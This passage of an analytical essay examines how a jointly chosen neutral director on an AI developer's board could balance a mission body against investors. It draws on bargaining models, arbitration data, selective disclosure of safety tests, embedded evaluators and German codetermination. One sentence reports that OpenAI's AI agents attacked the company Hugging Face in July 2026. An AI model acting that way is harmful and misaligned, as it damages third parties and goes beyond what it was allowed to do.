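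Lists of directors don't show how anyone voted, or how often the third director helped the two sides settle before a vote. Ewens and Malenko cite Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who recalled helping a board compromise over equity grants when he was an independent director. His account makes the mediating role more plausible, but it's one director's recollection of his own work.

It is also unclear whether independent directors make startups more successful. Ewens and Malenko suggest that they might, but promising companies may simply attract better directors. Companies also reach a fourth round only if investors want to keep funding them. Ewens and Malenko still found the changes in board composition among startups that had survived for a given number of years, so the failure of weaker companies doesn't explain them. That check can't show whether the directors improved the survivors'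 results.

Company sales provide some evidence of what happens when investors lack a majority. Preferred stock usually comes with a liquidation preference, which entitles investors to a set amount of the sale price before common stockholders receive anything. Suppose investors have a preference of $50 million and a buyer offers $45 million. If the investors control the board, they can accept and keep all the money, but if they have only two of five seats, they may have to give the common stockholders a few million dollars to win a third vote.

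In 2010 Broughman and Jesse Fried reported that such concessions do happen. According to Ewens and Malenko, common stockholders were more likely to receive money before investors had collected their full preference if investors did not control the board. The finding doesn't separate boards with a tie-breaking independent director from boards that founders controlled, so the independent director may not be the cause. An independent director paid in common stock would also receive part of the concession, and so might have a personal reason to hold out for one. A mission body that owns no shares would gain nothing from such a payment, so these sales are a poor guide to how a joint director would handle a dispute over safety.

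## Does agreement on a candidate produce a neutral director?

When two sides agree on a director, each has shown only that it prefers that person to what would happen without an agreement. The director may be neutral, but may also strongly favor the side that would be hurt less by an empty seat. The rule for what happens if the two sides can't agree therefore affects who gets the seat, even if it is never used.

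### How the fallback rule affects the choice

Invented numbers on the scale from the arbitration example can illustrate this. The mission side's ideal outcome is 0 and the commercial side's is 100. Suppose everyone knows where on the scale the board's decisions would fall under each candidate. The mission body proposes a candidate and the commercial side must consent, much as a board committee must consent to the trust's nominee for Anthropic's seventh seat.

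Suppose a commercially minded chief executive has a casting vote, so that leaving the seat empty would produce board decisions at 80, where higher numbers favor the commercial side. The commercial side then has no reason to accept anyone below 80, and it will refuse candidates at 50 however often the mission body proposes them. Now suppose the mission side has the casting vote, so that an empty seat would produce decisions at 20. The commercial side will accept anyone at 20 or above, so the mission body can propose someone at 20. The rights to propose and refuse are the same in both cases, but the agreed directors are 60 points apart.

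The right to nominate gains the mission body no more than an empty seat would in either case. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, found a similar limit in a model of local budgets. An official who wants to spend as much as possible, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control. When that level is at or above what the median voter wants, the official can't win a majority for anything higher.

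The right to propose matters more if both sides dislike the fallback. Suppose an empty seat would still yield 80 but would also hurt each side as much as a 10-point move away from its preference, because customers and regulators distrust a company with an incomplete board. The commercial side would now accept any director at 70 or above, and the mission body any director at 90 or below. The director will be at 70 if the mission body proposes and at 90 if the commercial side does.

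A fallback can also be too extreme for the side it seems to favor. Suppose the investors fear a scandal and would prefer an outcome of 60. If an empty seat would yield 80, they will accept anyone between 40 and 80, since nobody in that range is further from 60 than the fallback. The mission body can therefore get 40. If an empty seat would yield 100, the investors will accept anyone down to 20, so the more commercial fallback helps the mission body. Romer and Rosenthal showed the same effect in budgets. As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, a lower fallback lets the official proposing the budget win approval for one at least as high, and often higher.

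Oregon later provided a test. Its school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit based on each district's 1916 spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal report that before 1987 the fallback if voters refused was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. This sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback, they found. A school referendum is very different from a negotiation over a board seat, but the finding supports the point that people accept less when the alternative is worse.

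The effect of an empty seat also depends on which decisions need the board's approval. If the company needs that approval to release a risky AI model, a tied vote blocks the release. But if executives can release the model unless the board stops them, a tie lets the release go ahead. A mission body that negotiates only over the wording of the joint seat could therefore overlook the rule that matters most, which is whether a release needs board approval. The side that benefits from deadlock may also reject good candidates for months without admitting that it wants the seat to stay empty.

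### Choosing from a list

The fallback matters less if both sides must choose from a list of names under a procedure that always produces a winner. Arbitration agencies commonly work this way. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight compared a common procedure with one they designed, called shortlisting. The table lists both, along with three other ways to fill a seat.

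| Procedure | How it works | What determines the result if the sides want opposite things |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and consent | One side names a person and the other accepts or refuses | The fallback rule |
| Alternate strikes | The sides take turns removing names until one is left | The middle of the list |
| Ranking with vetoes | Both sides remove just under half the names at the same time and rank the rest, and the best combined rank wins | The middle of the list |
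| Shortlisting | One side picks just over half the names and the other chooses one of them | The middle of the list |
| Outside appointer | A third party chooses | The appointer's judgment |

Suppose a list has five candidates, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a scale where higher numbers are closer to the commercial side. Under ranking with vetoes, the mission side removes 70 and 90, the commercial side removes 10 and 30, and the candidate at 50 gets the seat. Under shortlisting, the mission side offers 10, 30 and 50, and the commercial side picks 50. Alternate strikes also select 50. But if the list runs from 50 to 90 in steps of ten, all three procedures select 70. Whoever draws up the list can therefore tilt the result before either side removes a name. At a company, the list could come from a search firm that the executives hired.

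The two sides will agree about some candidates, since both want someone competent. De Clippel and colleagues found such agreement in cases from New Jersey's public employment agency between 1985 and 1996, where unions and employers often vetoed the same arbitrators. Partial agreement gives each side a reason to misuse its vetoes.

Suppose the mission side ranks five candidates in the order A, B, C, D, E. The commercial side prefers B to A but otherwise agrees. If both sides are honest, they remove D and E, and a lottery decides between A and B. The mission side can do better by removing B and leaving the commercial side to remove D and E. But if the commercial side likewise removes A, the seat goes to C, whom both sides rank below A and B.

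De Clippel and colleagues wanted a procedure that meets two conditions when both sides act strategically. There should be no other candidate whom both sides prefer to the winner, and each side should get at least its middle choice. They proved that no procedure in which the sides act simultaneously can guarantee both. Shortlisting can, because the second side sees the shortlist before it chooses and the first side can predict that choice.

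They then ran an experiment with 158 students at New York University. Pairs of students chose among five options that were worth between nothing and a dollar to each of them. Seventy students used ranking with vetoes and 88 used shortlisting. Both groups did 40 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how often the chosen option failed at least one of the two conditions.

| Students' preferences | Ranking with vetoes | Shortlisting |
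|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with a compromise that both ranked second | 12% | 11% |
| One student's favorite was the other's last choice, but they agreed about some other options | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better by a statistically significant margin in every case except the third. In that case, some students left the compromise off the shortlist to push their partner into picking the option the students liked best. Some partners retaliated by choosing an option that was worse for both. Directors who have to work together afterward might have even more reason to resent this tactic.

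Shortlisting raised the students' combined earnings by only 2 to 3 per cent in the three cases where their interests were not completely opposed. A more serious limitation is that the students knew exactly what each option was worth to them and to their partner. De Clippel and colleagues defend the assumption of equal information for unions and employers, who deal with each other for years and receive the same résumés, but it may not hold for a mission body and a group of investors.

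### How equal rights can favor the better-informed side

Suppose the mission side can't tell the five candidates at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 apart, while the commercial side knows them well. The mission side removes two names at random, and the commercial side then removes two of the remaining three. The winner will be at 90 six times in ten, at 70 three times in ten and at 50 once in ten, for an average of 80. If both sides had known the candidates, the winner would have been at 50. The mission side's ignorance therefore shifts the average result 30 points toward the commercial side, even though each side had two vetoes.

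Fewer vetoes would reduce the damage. If each side could remove only one name and a lottery chose among the remaining three, the average would be 62.

There is good evidence of this effect in disputes between American investors and their financial advisers. Almost all brokerage contracts require customers to take such disputes to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A computer generates a random list, usually with ten potential arbitrators for each place on the panel. The customer and the firm have equal rights to strike names from the list and rank the rest. Since 2007 FINRA has limited the number of strikes, initially to four per list for each side.

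Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how far each arbitrator leaned toward the industry by comparing the arbitrator's awards with others in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

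For 536 cases, Egan and colleagues could also see the random lists of candidates. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to get a case than those who gave above-average awards. The comparison is between people on the lists for the same case, so differences between cases can't easily explain the result. If customers and firms were equally good at removing arbitrators who favored their opponents, arbitrators who leaned toward the industry would have no better chance of selection than others.

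Two further findings suggest that information is the reason. Customers who hired lawyers specializing in arbitration got arbitrators whose awards were about 8 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned when customers represented themselves. These customers may have differed in other ways, such as being wealthier or more careful. The second finding is stronger evidence. Before 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked, and after FINRA imposed the limit, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

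The arbitrators also have a reason to favour the firms, because FINRA pays them only for the cases they hear and the firms can strike their names. In a model by Egan and colleagues, arbitrators start with unbiased views of a fair award but compete to be acceptable to the side that knows their records. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 per cent of that difference comes from the firms' skill at striking names and 40 per cent from the competition among arbitrators. Even a well-informed customer can't avoid the effect of this competition, because it affects every arbitrator on the list.

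The same model predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because a more valuable appointment gives them more reason to please the firms. Generous pay could similarly lead a joint director to favor one side if candidates think that side will examine their records more closely. These estimates are less certain than the findings about the lists because they depend on inferences about the awards arbitrators would otherwise consider fair.

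When both sides are well informed, competition to be selected should make arbitrators more balanced, because each side will strike candidates who obviously favor the other. Egan and colleagues accept that this argument works well for disputes between unions and employers. A mission body's prospects of getting a neutral director therefore depend on whether it is well informed about the candidates, like a union, or poorly informed, like a brokerage customer.

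In some respects, a mission body is much more like a union than like a customer in a FINRA arbitration. It may fill many seats over the years, and it can spend months investigating one candidate, while a customer may have to judge 30 names in a single dispute. But the company's investors and executives may already have worked with the candidates, as some startup investors had in Ewens and Malenko's data. A mission body also needs to know how a candidate would vote if a safety measure threatened revenue, and few people have a record of such decisions. Customers chose FINRA arbitrators badly even though the arbitrators' past awards are published.

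A mission body can learn more about a candidate by paying for its own search firm and interviewing people who have served with the candidate. If the company's managers hire the only adviser, the mission body will judge candidates on information that those managers helped select.

### The prospect of future appointments

A director with no ties to either side when they agreed on her may still hope for a job from one of them later. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, argues that courts focus too much on whether directors fear punishment from a controlling shareholder and too little on whether they hope for a reward.

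Lin studied freezeouts, in which a controlling shareholder buys out all the other shareholders. The controller wants a low price, so a committee of independent directors usually negotiates for the others. The study covered 88 freezeouts of Delaware companies announced between 2000 and 2014, involving 222 directors and 77 controllers. Lin found that 36 per cent of the controllers had given at least one of these directors a board seat or an executive job at another company they controlled. One in five directors had served at two or more companies with the same controller.

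The investor Ronald Perelman bought out the other shareholders of M & F Worldwide after negotiating with a committee of four independent directors. Less than a year after the buyout closed, two of the four joined the boards of other companies he controlled.

The practice was concentrated among controllers with more jobs to offer. Of those who controlled several public companies, 54.8 per cent had repeat relationships with their independent directors, compared with 4.5 per cent of those with fewer companies. Individual controllers were also more likely to have such relationships than families or widely held corporations, perhaps because one person can offer jobs without consulting anyone.

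Lin's data show that controllers reappoint such directors, but not that the directors accepted lower prices in return. A controller might reappoint a director simply because she did the job well. There is also a long dispute about whether a reputation for standing up to management helps or hurts a director's career. Some studies Lin reviews found that directors who acted in shareholders' interests gained more board seats, while others found that even serious failures did directors' careers little harm.

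Even so, the investors on an AI developer's board would be better able than the mission body to reward a director. Lin cites venture capital firms as an example of controllers who are repeat players, whereas a mission body normally oversees one company. The usual tests of independence wouldn't detect this difference because they cover only the director's past and present ties.

### Remedies and their costs

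At companies with a controlling shareholder, the controller normally decides whether independent directors get and keep their seats, so even honest directors have reasons to go along with the controller's wishes. In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving outside shareholders at least a veto over the appointment, re-election and removal of some of these directors.

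Bebchuk and Hamdani's example of this problem is Google's 2012 plan to issue nonvoting shares, which let the company raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated the terms, but those directors owed their seats to the founders. They argue that directors whom the outside shareholders could have vetoed would have had more reason to resist. The United Kingdom, Italy and Israel have introduced rules that give outside shareholders a say in choosing independent directors, and the American Stock Exchange once imposed a similar rule on some companies with two classes of shares.

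The choice of independent directors has since become more important. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) describe a recent amendment under which approval by independent directors is enough to protect most decisions where a controller has a conflict of interest. Only freezeouts still require approval by outside shareholders as well.

A veto over appointments still has the weakness shown in the fallback example, because it helps its holder only as much as leaving the seat empty would. Bebchuk and Hamdani acknowledge that vetoes may not be enough and consider letting outside shareholders decide on their own whether to re-elect or remove a director. If a mission body had that power, the director would have to worry about its approval rather than the investors'. That might reasonably offset the investors' influence if they control most of her future job prospects, but she would no longer be formally neutral.

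Bebchuk and Hamdani also limit what these directors do. They would play a leading role only in decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, and there would be too few of them to run the company. These limits address the objection that outside shareholders could interfere with ordinary business. Separating such conflicts from ordinary business is harder at an AI developer, where the choice of when to release a model may involve safety, revenue and strategy together. A company could give the joint director a special vote on a written list of safety decisions, but the two sides would then argue about what belonged on the list.

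A single long term with no reappointment only removes the director's need to please anyone in order to keep the seat. She may still want a job elsewhere, as the directors in Lin's study could, so the company would also have to bar her from working for either side for some years afterward. A bar that covered every company in a large venture fund's portfolio might drive away many of the best candidates. A long term also makes it harder to correct a mistaken appointment. If both sides thought a director was at 50 and she turns out to be at 80, the mission body may be unable to replace her for six or eight years. Knowing this, both sides would probably bargain harder over the appointment and leave the seat empty for longer.

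Allowing removal only if both sides agree protects the director from threats by either side, and goes further than the majority rule in the NVCA's model agreement. However, a director who consistently favors one side will have that side's protection. The rule therefore works for misconduct or incompetence that both sides can see, but gives no remedy for bias. At a Delaware company, the stockholders would also have to promise not to use their own power to remove the director.

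An outside appointer who chooses after a deadline changes what happens if the two sides fail to agree. If both sides expect the appointer to pick someone at 50, the commercial side will refuse anyone below 50 and the mission body will refuse anyone above it. They then have little reason to delay, and it no longer matters much which side makes the proposal.

The two sides would have a positive reason to agree if they were unsure whom the appointer would choose. Suppose the appointer is equally likely to choose someone at 20 or at 80, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The commercial side would then accept anyone above about 42 and the mission body anyone below about 58, so both would prefer any candidate between those points to leaving the choice to the appointer. The side that proposes the candidate can still get most of the benefit, but the director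 will be fairly close to the middle.

The two sides have to choose the appointer in advance, perhaps a retired judge or an arbitration body, and that choice raises some of the same problems. An appointer unfamiliar with AI may rely on recommendations from executives and investors. If the two sides therefore expect the appointer to choose someone at 65, they will agree on a director at about 65 themselves. Either side might also lobby the appointer as the deadline approaches.

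The appointer could instead list five candidates and let the two sides choose by shortlisting. Neither side would then control the list or gain from leaving the seat empty, but the side that knew the candidates better would still have an advantage.

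## Can an outsider decide well on information that one side supplies?

Managers can sway an impartial director by controlling what she learns about the company. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) points out that many directors have full-time jobs elsewhere and rely on the chief executive for the facts they need.

Suppose an AI developer's board must decide whether to release a new model, and the executives want to release it. They can influence the joint director without telling her anything false. They draft the agenda, so they can keep the release off it until they have promised customers a date and a delay would cost more. They can also send 400 pages of test results the evening before the meeting, when she has time to read only the executives' summary.

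The executives also choose which options to cost. They might estimate the revenue from an immediate release and the loss from a six-month delay, but not the cost of releasing to fifty customers first. In Broughman's model, the third director moderates both sides because she would vote for a compromise, but she can't easily vote for one that nobody has worked out.

An independent director's judgment also depends on whom she hears from. A product manager may present the test results to her in place of the tester who found a problem. An outside consultant may reassure her even though executives asked the consultant only whether the tests followed industry practice, not whether the model was dangerous. Executives can also conceal information. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candor when it dismissed its chief executive in November 2023.

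### Why a chief executive may tell a stricter board less

In a 2007 Journal of Finance article, Adams and Ferreira model a board that both advises the chief executive and can overrule him. The chief executive first learns which projects are worth considering, then decides whether to tell the directors. If he tells them, they can work out which of those projects is best for shareholders.

The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and he values being in control. The board chooses how closely to monitor him, which sets the probability that it takes over the decision. If it doesn't take over, he decides and the board can only advise.

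An informed board gives him better advice, but it is also more likely to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira show that he shares his information only if

M − S ≥ I × S × (b − S).

M is the uncertainty he faces about the best project without useful advice, and S is the uncertainty that remains after an informed board advises him. The left side is therefore the benefit of better advice. I is the board's independence, from zero to one, and I × S is how much the probability of being overruled rises if he informs the board. The value he places on control is b, and subtracting S accounts for the better decision an informed board would make.

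Suppose better advice is worth $3 million to a chief executive and being overruled would cost him $20 million. If informing the board makes it 10 percentage points more likely to overrule him, his expected loss is $2 million, so he tells the directors what he knows. With a more independent board, the increase might be 20 points and the expected loss $4 million, so he keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira find a threshold of board independence below which he always shares the information and above which he never does.

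The model treats the board as a single decision-maker, but the same reasoning suggests that executives have a much stronger incentive to withhold information from a jointly designated director whose vote could stop them than from a director whose bloc will lose anyway.

In the model, shareholders sometimes do best with a friendlier board because the chief executive will share information with it. A mission body that accepted a friendlier joint director for this reason would trade some of her neutrality for information. A fully independent board can still be the best choice even if the chief executive tells it nothing, but only if it has a good enough chance of learning the facts without him. A strict director is therefore more useful if she has her own sources of information.

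Some European companies have one board to advise and another to supervise, so the chief executive can confide in his advisers without giving them a reason to overrule him. With this structure, the joint director would leave advice to others.

### Evidence from companies that had to add outside directors

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, tested whether outside directors do better at companies that outsiders can easily understand. They used American rules introduced between 1999 and 2003, which required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and a majority of independent directors. Simply comparing boards could mislead, because a company in trouble may appoint outsiders in response.

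Some companies already met these requirements in 2000, while others had to add independent directors. Tung (2011) explains in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that the study compared how the two groups' performance changed between 2000 and 2005.

Duchin and colleagues used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to measure how hard a company is for outsiders to understand. They assumed it is harder if few analysts follow the company, if the analysts disagree, or if their forecasts turn out to be wrong. They combined these three measures into an index.

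Adding independent directors had no statistically significant effect on average, but the average combined positive and negative effects. The table shows the changes Tung reports for a 10 per cent increase in the percentage of independent directors. Tobin's Q compares the market value of a company's assets with the cost of replacing them.

| Cost of information | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Annual stock return |
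|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of companies | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Highest quarter of companies | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

Directors' expertise, including financial expertise, had no significant effect on performance. This suggests that a well-qualified outsider may still do badly without good information. However, the study did not measure the technical knowledge that an AI developer's director would need.

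Tung raises two doubts about the index. Directors can see much more than analysts, so a company that confuses analysts may be clear to its own board. Managers also influence analysts' forecasts through their guidance, so the index may partly reflect how the company is run. The study also measured financial performance, which would count a director who protected the public at the shareholders' expense as a failure. The study is much better evidence that outside directors need information than that an AI developer should have fewer of them.

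### How selective evidence changes an impartial vote

Suppose the joint director initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She will vote for release if the evidence makes safety more likely than not. The company has run ten separate tests. A safe model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each one, and an unsafe model has a 50 per cent chance. This model passed five and failed five, but the executives show her only the passes.

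A safe model is 1.6 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, and only 0.4 times as likely to fail it. If the director treats the five passes as all the evidence, the odds that the model is safe rise from 1 to 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, which raises the probability from 50 to 91 per cent. With all ten results, the odds would be 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.11, and the probability would fall to 10 per cent. She votes for release, but she would have voted against it if she had seen all ten results.

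She can correct for this if she knows that the company ran ten tests and always shows its five best results. She can then infer from five passes only that the model passed at least five of the ten. A safe model does so 99 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 62 per cent, so she puts the probability that the model is safe at 61 per cent. That estimate is accurate, since 61 per cent of the models presented to her this way would be safe. But she still votes for release, because she can't tell a model that passed five tests from one that passed nine.

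The table compares her votes over many such decisions, half of them about safe models. If she saw every result, she would require at least seven passes.

| What the director sees | Votes to release a safe model | Votes to release an unsafe model | Votes to release overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 88% | 17% | 53% |
| The five best results, which she knows the company selected | 99% | 62% | 81% |

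Executives who always want to release can expect the independent director to vote with them about four times in five, even though she favors neither side and knows that they select the evidence.

### When can a director discount what she is told?

A more demanding director could treat every missing result as a failure. If she saw only five passes, she would then put the probability that the model is safe at 10 per cent and vote against release. Executives whose model had passed seven tests would have to show her all seven to win her vote. Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of disclosure in 1981, and Adams and Ferreira cite his work as a classic treatment of verifiable information.

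This seems to contradict Adams and Ferreira's finding that strict boards learn less, but the two cases differ in what happens if the board doesn't act. In their model, the chief executive keeps the decision unless the board takes it from him, so he can protect himself by staying silent. If the company can't release a model without the board's approval, staying silent may prevent the release. A strict director will therefore probably learn more if executives need her vote than if they only need to avoid her opposition.

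Her approach works only if she knows what is missing. If the company had run twenty tests instead of ten, even an unsafe model would pass at least five of them more than 99 per cent of the time. She would then learn almost nothing from five passes, and she would still be too confident if she assumed there had been ten tests.

Evidence may be missing because nobody produced it. Executives who expect a bad result can decide not to run the test, then truthfully tell the independent director that they have nothing more to show. A board could in principle punish a chief executive for withholding information, but Adams and Ferreira note that directors spend little time at the company and may not know what to ask for. If the chief executive often has nothing to report, punishing silence would also punish him when he is being honest.

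Trust can also weaken her skepticism. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for backgrounds that directors shared with the chief executive, such as the same university, region or military service, and treated a director with two or more such ties as socially dependent. Chief executives' pay averaged $12.8 million a year, and it was an average of $3.3 million lower if most directors were independent both formally and socially. The study concerned pay, not disclosure, but it suggests that directors who pass the formal tests can still be too willing to trust a chief executive.

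A rival source of evidence would help the independent director more than skepticism would. If the mission body's directors could see all ten results, they would have good reason to show her the five failures. But they can't if they receive only the same selected papers she does.

### Giving the director her own sources

The joint director could have a right to see the raw results and a complete list of tests, including any that the company planned and then cancelled. The list would show her how much was missing. She would still need help reading the results, because even specialists struggle with the volume. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers investigated, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit. They had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material, according to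 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

An independent director with a budget that the chief executive can't cut could hire her own advisers. But the advisers would need the company's data, so the budget would help little unless they shared her right of access.

Safety staff could also report directly to her or to a board committee without going through the chief executive, but they may not feel free to do so if he can dismiss them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that two of them believed the reason was their communications with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of the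 dismissed employees said that former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. For a reporting line to the board to work, the directors would therefore need some control over dismissals.

A board safety committee could work like an audit committee, which American rules require listed companies to fill entirely with independent directors. The safety committee could commission evaluations and receive the reports directly. The joint director would need to sit on it, or she would depend on a summary from colleagues who might all belong to one bloc.

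### What developers promised about outside evaluators in 2026

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer and can examine its models, records and practices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Their work would include reporting incidents and checking whether the company followed its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar pledge.

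AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, which it pays directly for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. That choice seems hard to reconcile with the second condition.

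According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at the company by mid-October and would publish its risk assessments. Gyges had already objected that METR had close social ties to Anthropic's staff and that Anthropic could revoke METR's access at any time. A company could partly answer the second objection by requiring the joint director's consent before it restricts or dismisses an evaluator.

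In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It let them see some of the models, source code and monitoring records that its own researchers use. But Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to.

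NPR reports that if other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. An evaluator under these terms shares some of the joint director's problems, because the company still influences whom it hears from.

The developers also limit what evaluators can publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, though not merely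 because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

These promises mostly concern what the public will learn, and they don't guarantee that directors will receive the full reports. When Amodei committed to having evaluators report incidents, he did not specify whether they would report them to the board, and CNBC described the reporting structure as unsettled in October. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

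A published report could also reach the joint director too late. Apollo's team is due to work inside OpenAI for four months, and the board might have to vote on a release before the team finishes. To use the evaluators' work, she would need their unredacted findings so far, and a list of what the company had withheld from them, before she voted.

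## How have neutral seats worked between capital and labour?

German coal and steel companies and an American miners' benefit fund are the closest precedents for a neutral seat between investors and a mission body. In both, owners shared control with a side that wanted something other than a return on capital, and a jointly chosen member could cast the deciding vote. The German boards rarely split, which makes the neutral member's influence hard to see. At the American fund, the neutral trustee sided with the union for almost twenty years, while the fund kept much of its money in a bank that the union controlled.

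### Where the eleventh seat came from

A German stock corporation has two boards. The managing board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints the managers and controls long-range financial policy. Nobody can sit on both. Under codetermination, both employees and shareholders have seats on the supervisory board.

In *Codetermination and German Politics*, Spiro (1956) traced the neutral seat to the British occupation of the Ruhr. British officials wanted to break up the steel trusts and restart production, but most of the old managers were in internment camps or otherwise unacceptable to them. The trade unions were willing to help and asked for a share in management. Four steel companies, and eventually 24, got boards with five members for the shareholders, five for labour and an eleventh, the chairman, who represented the German trustee body that worked under the British.

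That arrangement relied on an outside appointer with power over the whole industry. When West Germany replaced the occupation rules with its own law, the two sides needed another way to fill the seat. Pahl (1951), writing from the union side in *Summary of Key Aspects of the Law Governing Codetermination*, referred to the "hotly contested eleventh man". The metalworkers' and mineworkers' unions voted overwhelmingly to strike for their demands, and parliament passed the law in May 1951.

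### How the law fills the seat

The *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (juris, 1951) applies to coal, iron and steel companies that normally have more than 1,000 employees. It gives capital and labour four representatives and one "further member" each on the supervisory board, and adds an eleventh member.

The eleventh member and the two further members must pass the same test of independence. They cannot represent a union or an employers' association, or have done so in the past year. They also cannot work for the company or have a substantial financial interest in it. Yet Spiro describes the two further members as outsiders known to sympathize with the side that chose them. Passing the test doesn't make someone neutral, so the eleventh member's neutrality has to come from how the two sides choose that person.

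The shareholders' meeting formally elects the eleventh member, but the other ten members propose the candidate. A proposal needs six of their ten votes, including at least three from each side. A candidate with five labour votes and two shareholder votes would fail despite having seven votes, but one or two dissenters on either side can't block a candidate the rest accept.

If the ten members can't agree, or the shareholders' meeting rejects their candidate, each side elects two members of a mediation committee. The committee has a month to propose three candidates to the shareholders' meeting, which is supposed to elect one of them. The meeting can reject all three only for an important reason, such as that none could be relied on to work for the company's benefit, and it must state its reasons in a formal resolution.

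The committee can challenge the refusal in a regional appeal court. If the court finds the refusal unjustified, the shareholders must elect one of the three. If the court upholds it, the committee proposes three more people, and the shareholders and the court go through the same steps again. If the court upholds the second refusal too, or if the committee proposes nobody, the shareholders' meeting chooses the eleventh member alone.

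The final fallback therefore favours the shareholders, and they may be able to reach it quickly. The law has no rule for breaking a tie on the mediation committee, so if the shareholders' two members vote against every candidate labour could accept, the committee may have no list to submit. The shareholders can then elect anyone who passes the independence test.

The law is stricter about boycotts. If committee members stay away without a good excuse, the remaining members can act as long as there are at least two of them. Labour's two members could therefore write the list alone if the shareholders' two boycotted, so the shareholders' members would do better to attend and vote against every candidate.

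The eleventh member is much harder to remove than to block. Any three board members from either side can ask a court to remove that person, but only the court can do so, and it needs an important reason. This protects the seat better than the majority rule in the NVCA's model agreement does.

Companies with more share capital can have boards of 15 or 21 members, still with one neutral seat between two equal blocs. The neutral member's Shapley-Shubik index is one third on all these boards, as it is on a startup's 2-2-1 board.

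### What happened on the boards

By 1956 no company had used the mediation procedure, according to Spiro. Split votes were very rare. When a board couldn't agree, the chairman usually postponed the decision until the members reached agreement.

Members of the same bloc also didn't always vote together. In one dispute, the works council's representatives wanted a large Christmas bonus for employees. Some of the shareholders' representatives supported them because they hoped a generous bonus would make it easier to pay higher dividends. The union's representatives and all the managers voted against the bonus and eventually won.

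Shareholders didn't exploit the fallback, for two likely reasons. Until about 1953 trustees represented the original shareholders on these boards, and Spiro found more friction once the owners returned. Labour could also retaliate outside the boardroom. In January 1955 the industrialist Hermann Reusch said the unions had won codetermination by "brutal blackmail". His own employees went on strike for a day, and steel and coal workers across the Ruhr soon did the same. Shareholders who imposed their own eleventh member could have expected at least as strong a reaction.

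The West German government later asked nine academics, led by Kurt Biedenkopf, to evaluate codetermination. According to Neumann's *Der Bericht der Mitbestimmungskommission* (1971), they found in their 1970 report no paralysis on the boards with equal representation, and no conflict that had harmed or seriously delayed strategic decisions. Labour mainly used its influence to make "social corrections" to the managers' plans.

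The commission's evidence had weaknesses. The commission interviewed 55 people who held positions in the system, for between one and two and a half hours each, and sent out a questionnaire of about 30 pages. Neumann objected that the surveys did not amount to proof by the standards of social research. In several companies, managers, the supervisory board and the works council had consulted one another about their answers, which probably made relations look smoother than they were.

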